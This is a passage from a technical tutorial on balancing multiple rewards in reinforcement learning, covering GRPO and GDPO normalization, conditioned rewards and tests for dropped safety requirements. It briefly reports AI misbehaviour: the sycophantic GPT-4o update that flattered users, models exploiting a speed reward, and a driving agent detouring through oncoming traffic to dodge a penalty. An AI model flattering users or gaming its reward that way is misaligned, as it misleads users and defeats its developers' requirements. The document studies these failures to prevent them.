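Each figure comes from a single run, but other runs in the paper suggest why the imbalance matters. A model trained on confidence alone ended up repeating a short template and solved no problems. Training on agreement alone cut the success rate from 71.8 per cent to zero within 20 steps. The model needed both rewards, but adding them before normalizing left one with little effect.

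### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

A reward can also lose influence when a developer adds others. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, explained that the update had combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

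The formula for effective weights shows how this can happen without anyone lowering a weight. Adding a second, uncorrelated reward with the same spread reduces the effective weight of the first from 1 to 0.71. Adding a third such reward reduces it to 0.58. The effect on flattery can be worse, because people often like agreeable answers. If the ratings reward flattery more than the primary reward penalizes it, the total reward favours flattery.

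OpenAI did not publish its weights or say how it normalized the rewards, so this arithmetic illustrates OpenAI's explanation but can't confirm it. The case shows that a developer who adds a reward should check that the model still meets the requirements the existing rewards enforce. OpenAI's release tests did not include one for sycophancy.

### Normalizing each reward separately

Liu and colleagues propose an alternative to GRPO called GDPO, short for group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization. It normalizes each reward within the group before adding them up:

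zₖ = (score on reward k − group mean of reward k) ÷ group standard deviation of reward k

A = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

GDPO then normalizes A over all the prompts in the batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Without this step, training occasionally failed.

In the example, the normalized correctness scores are 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the normalized format scores are −1, 1, −1 and 1. The sums are 0, 2, −2 and 0, so correctness and format now count equally. A correct call in the wrong format gets the same advantage as a wrong call in the right format. Equal weighting suits a developer whose software can't read badly formatted calls, but it gives too much weight to a cosmetic requirement. GDPO is an example of the "equal influence" rule discussed earlier and shares its drawback, which is that the effective weights depend on how much the model's current answers vary.

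Liu and colleagues also argue that adding the rewards before normalizing them loses information. For example, suppose two answers are scored on two pass-or-fail requirements, and one answer meets neither. GRPO gives the pair advantages of −1 and 1 whether the other answer meets one requirement or both, whereas GDPO gives −2 and 2 if it meets both.

*BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for graded rewards, which is that once the algorithm has added the rewards, it can't distinguish between answers with the same total. But this is a fault only if the weights are wrong. If the weights match how much of one reward the developer would trade for another, answers with equal totals are equally good and should get equal advantages.

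GDPO doesn't always recover the lost distinction either. In another example by Liu and colleagues, three answers score 1, 1 and 0 on one requirement and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero. With equal weights, GDPO does too, because the normalized scores on the two requirements are opposites and cancel out. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' claim that GDPO gives nonzero advantages here.

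### GDPO in experiments

Liu and colleagues trained two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on 4,000 tool-calling examples, with four answers per request. They also tested GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, a variant DeepSeek used for its V3.2 model. The results are averages over five runs.

| Model | Training | Correct format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Before training | 4.7% | 17.9% |
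| | GRPO | 76.3% | 30.2% |
| | GRPO without the division | 0% | 29.3% |
| | GDPO | 80.7% | 32.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | Before training | 58.4% | 31.9% |
| | GRPO | 81.6% | 39.2% |
| | GDPO | 82.2% | 40.9% |

GDPO did better on both measures, but its advantage in format was only 0.6 percentage points for the larger model. Models trained with GRPO also followed the format in most answers. The six-to-one difference in scale weakened the format requirement but did not cause the model to drop it.

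The model trained without dividing by the group's standard deviation ignored the format completely. Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability. The ratio of the correctness reward to the format reward can't be the whole explanation, since within a group it is six to one with or without the division. The model may learn format mainly from groups in which all the answers are equally correct. If such a group has format scores of 0, 1, 0 and 1, GRPO gives advantages of −1 and 1, as large as those for correctness in other groups. Without the division, the format advantages are −0.5 and 0.5, compared with −3 and 3 for correctness in other groups. The division may therefore have given the format requirement most of its influence.

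Pan and colleagues tested GDPO on a model that designs presentation slides. Four rewards covered the slide's proportions, empty space, colliding elements and visual balance. The researchers shaped three of the rewards by setting an upper and a lower threshold for each. Scores beyond a threshold count as equally good or equally bad, and scores in between are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, much as in range normalization. The reward for proportions has its own curve, which penalizes overlong slides more heavily. Lower numbers are better in the last three columns of the table.

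| Training | Correct proportions | Empty space | Collisions | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36% | 0.059 | 0.126 | 1.545 |
| Neither shaping nor GDPO | 77% | 0.068 | 0.144 | 0.963 |
| GDPO only | 84% | 0.039 | 0.136 | 1.277 |
| Shaping only | 75% | 0.032 | 0.087 | 1.071 |
| Shaping and GDPO | 85% | 0.033 | 0.072 | 1.111 |

With shaping in place, adding GDPO improved proportions and collisions but made the other two measures slightly worse. People rated the slides 3.56 with GDPO and 3.44 without it. Without shaping, training made collisions more frequent, with or without GDPO. GDPO, which equalizes the rewards' influence, did not fix this, but shaping, which changes how the reward scores collisions, did. If training neglects a requirement, the developer should therefore check how it is scored as well as its scale.

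### When one requirement is easier

Differences in scale don't explain every imbalance. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues trained models on 40,000 mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens, each either 0 or 1. Staying short was easier, and models trained with either GRPO or GDPO got nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps. Correctness dropped at first as the answers got shorter. It then recovered more with GDPO than with GRPO, and the smallest model trained with GRPO began to get less accurate again after about 400 steps.

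Liu and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, lowering the length weight, with a 7-billion-parameter model. They then tried a conditioned reward, which gives credit for a short answer only if the answer is also correct. The table shows the results with GDPO on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition with 30 problems.

| Length reward | Length weight | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
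| None (before training) | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For any short answer | 1 | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| | 0.5 | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| | 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% |
| Only for correct short answers | 1 | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| | 0.5 | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| | 0.25 | 57.7% | 32.8% |

Halving the length weight barely changed the model's behaviour. At the original weight, the conditioned reward raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. It is better for developers who put correctness first, but not for those who need a strict limit on length.

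A gain of 4.6 points on 30 problems could partly be luck, but average accuracy over five mathematics tests also rose, from 68.8 to 70.4 per cent. The average share of overlong answers rose too, from 0.2 to 4.9 per cent. With GRPO, the conditioned reward raised AIME accuracy from 50.2 to 53.3 per cent and the share of overlong answers from 2.1 to 29.2 per cent.

Conditioning changes the reward for wrong answers:

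| Answer | Separate rewards | Conditioned length reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct but long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

With separate rewards of equal weight, a model can make up for a wrong answer by keeping it short. Lowering the length weight to 0.5 breaks the tie between "correct but long" and "wrong but short", but a short wrong answer still gets a higher reward than a long wrong one. This matters most on hard problems. If every answer in a group is wrong, correctness contributes nothing to the advantages, and any positive length weight trains the model to write less. Under GRPO, the size of the weight doesn't affect these advantages, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it out. The conditioned reward gives every answer in such a group 0, so the model doesn't learn to cut short its attempts at problems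 it can't yet solve.

Liu and colleagues argue that changing the weight has a more predictable effect with the conditioned reward. Their GRPO results support this. As they lowered the length weight from 1 to 0.25, the share of overlong AIME answers rose steadily from 29.2 to 51.2 per cent. With GDPO, nearly the whole increase came from the first reduction, to 0.75, and further reductions made little difference, so a developer would still have to test each weight.

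Other projects use conditioned rewards to set priorities. Pan and colleagues gave a total reward of 0 to any slide that failed to display, so that no design score could make up for the failure. Ye and colleagues trained models to describe images and gave the reward for good language only if the description's length was within a set range relative to a reference description. The range has a lower limit because a model can avoid mistakes by saying very little. They chose a range over a penalty that grows with the difference in length because such a penalty could make the model settle on a length too early in training.

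### Conditioning helpfulness on safety

A conditioned reward can protect either helpfulness or safety, depending on the condition. If the developer gives the safety reward only when an answer is helpful, a refusal gets 0 and a helpful but dangerous answer gets the helpfulness reward. To put safety first, the developer has to give the helpfulness reward only when the answer is safe.

Conditioning the helpfulness reward on safety prevents the model from earning anything for unsafe help, but the weight on helpfulness still determines how much risk the model takes. Suppose a refusal earns 1, a safe and helpful answer earns 1 + h, and an unsafe one earns 0. As in the earlier calculation for a model that may decline to answer, answering has the higher expected reward only if the chance that the answer will be safe and helpful is above 1/(1 + h). With h = 0.25 the threshold is 80 per cent, but with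 h = 4 it is only 20 per cent, which many developers would consider reckless for dangerous topics.

### Requirements that every answer meets or violates

If all the answers in a group meet a requirement, or all violate it, separate normalization doesn't help, because identical scores contribute nothing to the advantages. When Pan and colleagues used a language model to score the slides, about 30 per cent of the groups received identical scores for all eight answers and were useless for training. With their programmed measurements and GDPO, only 0.14 per cent of groups had identical scores.

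When every answer gets the same score on the important requirement, the other rewards determine the update. *LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used rewards for correctness and speed to train a model that can write several tokens at a time. If every answer to a problem was wrong, only the speed reward counted, and the model often learned to exploit it. *LightningRL* therefore kept only problems with at least one correct answer and enough variation in speed. It also added a separate training term that directly makes correct answers more likely. Without this term, the correctness reward drifted downwards.

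For a safety requirement, the same filter would remove the prompts to which all the model's answers are unsafe, which are the ones where it most needs to improve. It is better to add a safe answer from another source, such as the scripted demonstrations mentioned earlier.

A requirement that almost every answer meets has the opposite problem. If one answer in a group of n violates it, that answer's normalized score is −√(n − 1). In a group of 16, the violating answer scores −3.87 and each of the others scores 0.26. If half the group violated the requirement, each violating answer would score only −1.

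Suppose half of 16 answers to a mathematics problem are correct and one of the correct ones is too long. With equal weights, and before GDPO's final batch step, the advantages are:

| Answer | Number of answers | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 7 | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| Wrong but short | 8 | −0.88 | −0.74 |
| Correct but long | 1 | −0.88 | −2.87 |

GDPO discourages the long correct answer nearly four times as strongly as it discourages a wrong one. This may be why, in Liu and colleagues' experiments, the longest answers kept getting shorter with GDPO but became much longer again after about 400 steps with GRPO.

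A large penalty for a rare violation is useful if the violation is serious and the score is correct. But safety scores often come from another model, which makes mistakes. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 is unsafe, and the scoring model also flags 1 harmless answer in 100. About ten out of eleven large penalties then fall on harmless answers, and the model may learn to avoid harmless topics. The developer can limit the size of these penalties by setting a minimum for the divisor. With a minimum of 0.5, a single violation among 16 answers gets −1.88 instead of −3.87.

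### Correlated rewards

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, examine what happens when rewards rise and fall together. The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus twice the covariance of each pair, so correlation changes the number by which GRPO divides. For two rewards with a standard deviation of 1, the effect is as follows:

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the total | Advantage of an answer 1 above the mean |
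|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.95 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| −0.9 | 0.45 | 2.24 |

The same difference in total reward leads to an update more than four times as large when the rewards conflict as when they agree. Hu and colleagues see this as a useful way for training to adapt. But when the helpfulness and safety rewards nearly cancel out, GRPO magnifies a small remaining difference that may be mostly scoring error.

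They object that a reward with a large scale can dominate the divisor in GRPO. In their example with three rewards, one accounts for 91 per cent of the total variance, so the strong correlation between the other two hardly affects the result. Their method, CorrGRPO, replaces the covariances in the divisor with correlations, which don't depend on scale.

CorrGRPO still adds up the rewards in their original units. In the tool-calling example, the two rewards are uncorrelated, so the divisor becomes √2 and the advantages are 1.77, 2.47, −2.47 and −1.77. Correctness still counts six times as much as format. CorrGRPO suits a developer who has chosen the weights deliberately and doesn't want normalization to change them, but it doesn't help a requirement whose reward has too small a scale.

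Hu and colleagues tested the method on programming, with seven rewards, including ones for valid syntax, running without errors, passing all the tests and speed. Their largest model solved 24.1 per cent of 228 problems with CorrGRPO, 16.2 per cent with GDPO and 15.8 per cent with GRPO. But only 80.7 per cent of its programs ran without errors with CorrGRPO, the same as before training, compared with 85.5 per cent with GRPO. Averaged over four programming tests, GDPO and GRPO scored within 0.2 percentage points of each other for the three smaller models, and GDPO scored 1.6 points higher for the largest. In these tests, separate normalization gave little of the benefit that Liu and colleagues found in tool calling.

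With GDPO, several correlated rewards can also give one concern too much weight. For example, a program must have valid syntax to run, and it must run to pass its tests. If rewards for valid syntax, running and passing tests each get the same weight as a safety reward, working code can count up to three times as much as safety. The developer can avoid this by dividing one weight among the three code rewards.

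Conditioning one reward on another makes the two correlated. Once all the answers in a group are short enough, the conditioned length reward is identical to the correctness reward, so correctness counts twice. This double counting probably isn't the main reason for the higher accuracy in the mathematics experiment, because halving the ordinary length weight also doubles the weight of correctness relative to length, and that raised accuracy only from 53.1 to 53.8 per cent.

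## Testing whether a requirement has been dropped

A designer can check for a dropped requirement before, during and after training. The earliest check needs only the reward formula and some arithmetic, while the most conclusive one requires retraining the agent.

### Before training: the trade implied by the weights

The designer needs the satisfaction rates of at least two policies to calculate a break-even weight, and these rates are rarely available before training. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes a check that needs only three imagined drives: one in which the car reaches its destination, one in which it crashes halfway, and one in which it stays parked. The designer calculates the undiscounted return G of each drive.

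The crash should score lower than staying parked. If it does, some mix of successful drives and crashes has the same average return as staying parked. Knox and colleagues call this the indifference point. If p is the share of successful drives, then

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Rearranging gives the number of successful drives per crash:

p/(1 − p) = [G(parked) − G(crash)] ÷ [G(success) − G(parked)]

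Adding 0.5 for the half-finished drive and multiplying by the length of the route gives the distance driven per collision.

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied 10 in detail, nine of which allowed this calculation. Under seven of the nine reward functions, crashing halfway scored higher than staying parked. One of the seven was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The table shows the two that passed and one that failed.

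| Reward function | Crash halfway | Parked | Success | Distance per collision at indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeTS-Drive (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 | 1.02 km |
| Isele and colleagues (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.11 km |
| CARLA (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | none, since the crash beats parking |

(The paper prints −515.71 for the LeTS-Drive crash, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. Its result of 1.02 km requires the full penalty.)

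LeTS-Drive has the strictest reward of the nine, but it would still give a parked car the same score as one that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the researchers estimate drunk American drivers aged 16 to 17 do. The estimate is rough and counts only collisions reported to the police, but neither problem is likely to explain a factor of 2,000.

The result also depends on the penalty for staying parked. Knox and colleagues assumed that a parked LeTS-Drive car would receive time penalties for 120 seconds. With 60 seconds, the indifference point would be 3.2 km per collision, still more than 600 times the drunk drivers' collision rate. If staying parked carried no penalty, even a successful drive would score lower than staying parked.

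The reward for CARLA, a driving simulator, contains a collision term that has almost no effect. As Knox and colleagues describe it, the car earns 1 for each metre of progress and loses 0.00002 for total collision damage, so 0.02 millimetres of driving makes up for wrecking the car. The main reason not to crash is that a crash ends the drive, and the car loses the reward it would have earned for further progress.

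One objection to stricter penalties is that an agent that still drives badly will learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a better policy, or begin with a small collision weight and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves. All eight research teams that described their reward design to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the terms or weights by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. This can produce a penalty that is small enough for a poor driver to learn from but too small once the agent is fully trained.

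### Whether later driving rewards do better

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most driving rewards were still plain sums with no priority for safety. They found only one validation method, a set of manual checks by Knox and colleagues, and considered it impractical for complex driving tasks.

Two later rewards are no stricter than LeTS-Drive's. The reward in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If a parked car scores zero, and ignoring the smaller terms for speed, progress and smoothness, 0.6 successful drives offset hitting a pedestrian. A car that hit a pedestrian on five drives out of eight and arrived on the other three would score the same as a parked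 car. Designers can also limit risk outside the reward, so the whole system may be stricter than its reward.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), each waypoint adds 0.25 to the reward, and waypoints are about five seconds apart. At the largest collision weight, a crash at 10 metres per second subtracts 2, as much as eight waypoints add. The penalty for one such collision therefore cancels the reward for about 0.4 km of driving.

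An indifference point doesn't predict how often a trained car will crash. Sisask and colleagues largely followed the reward design of Gigaflow, an earlier system that reportedly drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. Once a car can make progress without crashing, even a modest penalty favours the safe policy. The indifference point matters when the car can't make progress without some risk of crashing.

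A designer can also automate the search for bad trades. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) represents the reward as an automaton and checks it together with a model of the car. When a check fails, the software returns an example run, so the designer can see what is wrong with the reward before training starts.

### The calculation for the delivery robot

With weights of 10 for the depot, 5 for the wet floor and 1 for distance, a clean delivery scores 16 and a parked robot scores 6. A robot that bumps into someone halfway along a dry corridor and stops there keeps only the wet-floor points, so it scores 5. Attempting deliveries and staying parked have the same average score when there are (6 − 5) ÷ (16 − 6) = 0.1 clean deliveries per bump, which is the distance weight divided by the depot weight.

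| Weights (depot : wet floor : distance) | Clean deliveries per bump | Share of drives that may end in a bump |
|---|---|---|
| 10 : 5 : 1 | 0.1 | 91% |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 : 3.3 : 24.5 (from the ranges) | 24.5 | 4% |

With the original weights, a robot that bumped into someone on ten drives out of eleven would score as well as a parked one, which is easy to miss in a design document. The designer can also work backwards from an acceptable rate of bumps. One bump per 1,000 deliveries would require a distance weight 1,000 times the depot weight.

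However, with the other two weights at 1, the robot parks at any distance weight above 90. If every close pass is as bad as a bump, parking is correct, because none of the robot's routes is safe enough. If bumps are much worse than close passes, the reward needs a separate term for bumps.

### During training: a log for each requirement

A rise in the total reward can hide a drop in how often the robot meets a requirement. When the robot stops parking and learns the short route, its total rises from 6.00 to 14.26, but the wet-floor rate falls from 100 to 70 per cent and the distance rate from 100 to 96 per cent.

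Sisask and colleagues report a similar pattern in two models they tested on the same benchmark. The model with the higher overall driving score, 23 against 18, had far more red-light violations, 2.82 against 0.18 on the benchmark's measure. It also completed 67 per cent of its routes on average, compared with 36 per cent for the other model, which helped its score.

The log should therefore contain three figures for each requirement:

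- its own return, before weighting or clipping
- its satisfaction rate
- its share of the learning update

For methods that compare groups of answers, the effective weight described in the section on language models measures the last of these. The log should also include joint successes, episode lengths and the reasons episodes end.

Recordings can reveal different causes behind similar violation figures. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations. They estimate that in 84 per cent of them, the light had changed after the car crossed the stop line, which the benchmark counted as a violation but their training penalty did not. In the other 16 per cent, the car had steered around the stop line through the oncoming lane, where crossing carried no penalty. The red-light term had not been dropped in these cases, since it was probably the reason for the detour. A larger weight would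 only have increased the incentive to take it.

### Separate value estimates and influence

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) gives the critic one output for each reward term. Output Qᵢ(s, a) predicts the return from term i if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. The agent still chooses actions using Q, the weighted sum of these outputs.

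Ideally, one would measure a term's influence by training a second agent without the term and comparing the two agents' actions in each state. To avoid the extra training, MacGlashan and colleagues compare how the next small update would change the action with and without the term:

influence of term i = λ × ‖∇Q − ∇Q without term i‖

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the action, which gives the direction and steepness of the change in value, and λ is the step size. Since Q is a sum, the difference between the two gradients is wᵢ∇Qᵢ. A term that adds the same large amount whatever the agent does therefore has no influence. Dividing each term's influence by the total gives its fractional influence.

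With the original weights, the robot gains 0.20 on the depot term and loses 0.03 on the distance term if it drives the long route at normal speed instead of slowly. If the values change steadily with speed, the depot term has 87 per cent of the influence on speed, the distance term 13 per cent and the wet-floor term none.

The measure has two limits here. The distance term has some influence, but the robot still drives at normal speed, so the term is dropped. The wet-floor term has no influence on speed, but it keeps the robot from taking the short route through the puddle. Its influence would appear at the junction where the robot chooses a route. The designer should therefore check influence in the states where a requirement matters, not only its average over an episode.

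MacGlashan and colleagues plotted each reward term's influence over time for a simulated two-legged robot on an obstacle course. The reward for moving forward dominated except at two points, when the robot nearly fell into a pit and when it could no longer advance and stood still to avoid falling. In a lunar-lander task, several reward terms had little influence at any stage of training. The researchers suggest that such terms may be unnecessary or may need more attention.

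They also used the separate estimates to find and repair three problems:

- **Missing information.** The lander's predictions for the landing reward stayed flat after touchdown, although the reward was getting closer. The simulator waited many steps before paying it, and nothing the agent observed changed in the meantime. Adding the time since the lander had stopped moving improved the predictions.
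- **Impossible values.** The crash term could never be positive, but some of its predictions were. Limiting their sign made them easier to interpret but didn't change what the agent learned.
- **A penalty that discouraged exploration.** Early in training, the penalty for falling had more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the two-legged robot often stood still. Raising the penalty's weight gradually from 0.01 to 1 increased early progress over ten training runs.

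The last repair resembles the gradual increase in collision weight that Knox and colleagues propose. There is evidence that this increase speeds up learning, but not that it improves the final policy, because the method eventually learned good policies on both tasks without it.

Predicting every term separately is harder than predicting the sum, and a simple version of the method performed worse than the standard algorithm. After two corrections, it performed slightly better overall across eight tasks, though its results varied more. The influence measure also needs a critic that scores individual actions, so it doesn't apply to GRPO.

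*Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) uses separate estimates for each term too. It subtracts each term's value for one action from its value for another, then looks for the smallest set of terms that justifies the choice. For the delivery robot, the depot term alone justifies driving at normal speed. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also shows when the agent expects to collect each reward, which could reveal penalties that arrive too late.

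*Strategy Masking* (2025) multiplies each term's estimate by a number that the designer can change after training. Setting a term's number to zero gives a quick preview of deleting that term. However, the other estimates are still based on the old policy, so the result can differ from what retraining would produce. If the reward is a single block of code, the designer first has to split it into terms. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model for this. The designer should check that the terms still add up to the original reward.

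### After training: deleting the term and changing its weight

The direct test is to set the requirement's weight to zero, retrain with everything else unchanged, and compare the new policy's behaviour with the old one's. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023) comes close to this test. One of its simulated cars learned from a reward that did not penalize collisions. But that reward also added a general penalty for stopping, so either change could explain a difference in behaviour.

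Deleting terms one at a time can miss overlaps between them. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward that penalizes both collisions and repair costs. Removing either penalty might change nothing because the other still discourages collisions. If two terms cover the same concern, the designer should also test deleting them together.

Training at several weights shows why a deletion had no effect. With the other weights at 10 and 5, a perfect learner would give these results for the delivery robot:

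| Distance weight | Keeps distance | Reaches depot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 93% |
| 1 | 96% | 93% |
| 3 | 96% | 93% |
| 10 | 99% | 91% |
| 100 | 99% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0% |

The distance rate is flat up to a weight of 3 and higher at 10, so the original weight of 1 was too small. If the rate had stayed at 96 per cent at every weight, the agent might never have tried the safe behaviour, or a bug might have kept the distance term from reaching the learner. If the rate had fallen as the weight rose, the problem would be in the training, because the best policy for a larger weight can't score lower on that requirement.

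### How many episodes and training runs

If a policy violates a requirement with probability q in each episode, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent episodes is (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 0.01 and n = 300, this is about 5 per cent. Seeing no violations in 300 episodes therefore gives 95 per cent confidence only that the violation rate is below about 1 per cent. In general, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate after n episodes without a violation is about 3/n.

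| Violation rate to rule out | Episodes needed with no violations | Episodes needed with one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 |

Episodes in which the requirement never applied provide little evidence of whether it has been dropped. If the robot meets someone in only 5 per cent of episodes, 300 episodes contain about 15 encounters. If none of those 15 involves a violation, the violation rate per encounter could still be as high as 18 per cent.

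Comparing two policies takes more data than checking that one has few violations. The designer needs about 420 episodes of each policy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between distance rates of 96 and 99 per cent, and about 22,600 of each for rates of 96 and 96.5 per cent. If a test finds no difference, the designer should report how large a difference the test could have missed.

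More episodes can't replace more training runs, because two runs with the same reward can produce different policies. Suppose the designer trains three agents with the requirement's reward term and three without it. If the term has no effect, there is still a 1 in 20 chance that all three agents with the term will do better than all three without it. With five agents of each kind, the chance is 1 in 252.

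### Situations where requirements conflict

A high satisfaction rate doesn't prove that a requirement's own reward term had any effect. The cars that Sisask and colleagues trained had no term for stopping at stop signs, because the researchers treated every stop line as a yield line. The cars still stopped when another vehicle was approaching, presumably to avoid a collision. On routes with constant cross traffic, they might have seemed to obey stop signs.

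The difference was visible at empty junctions. The researchers watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations. In 62 per cent, there was no other vehicle that the car had to respond to. In 24 per cent, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14 per cent, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

A good conflict test therefore makes one requirement conflict with the delivery goal and removes other reasons for meeting that requirement. To test the wet-floor requirement, the designer can put a puddle on the quickest route and keep people away. To test distance-keeping, the designer can put someone beside a dry route where slowing down would delay the delivery. Running each test with and without the conflict, from the same starting position, shows whether the conflict changes the robot's behaviour.

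The designer should run the same tests on the agent trained without the distance term. If both agents slow down near people, something other than that term is responsible. Violation rates will usually be higher in these tests than in normal use, because the designer chose difficult situations.

### Symptoms, causes and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the term changes nothing, but a larger weight improves the rate | Weight below break-even | Calculate the break-even weight and retrain above it |
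| The rate is high with or without the term | Another term or an easy environment does the work | Run conflict tests and delete overlapping terms together |
| A scripted policy scores higher than the learned one | Training failed to find the better policy | Score both policies with the original weights over enough episodes |
| The term gives nearly every episode the same score | Violations or safe alternatives are too rare | Count both in each batch of training data |
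| The term varies but has little share of the update | Its scale is too small, or clipping removes it | Compare the spread of each term before and after clipping and normalization |
| Violations fall, and so do deliveries or episode lengths | The agent parks or ends episodes early | Log the goal rate and the reasons episodes end |
| Predicted and actual returns differ for one term | Critic error or missing information | Compare them separately for each term, especially near the end of episodes |
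| The rate is good in training but poor in tests | Different definitions of a violation, or situations missing from training | Apply one definition to both and inspect recordings |
| The penalty rarely applies, but the behaviour is still wrong | A loophole in how the term detects violations | Score the observed run again with the bad behaviour removed |
| Each requirement has a high rate, but joint success is much lower | Failures fall in different episodes | Count the episodes that meet every requirement |
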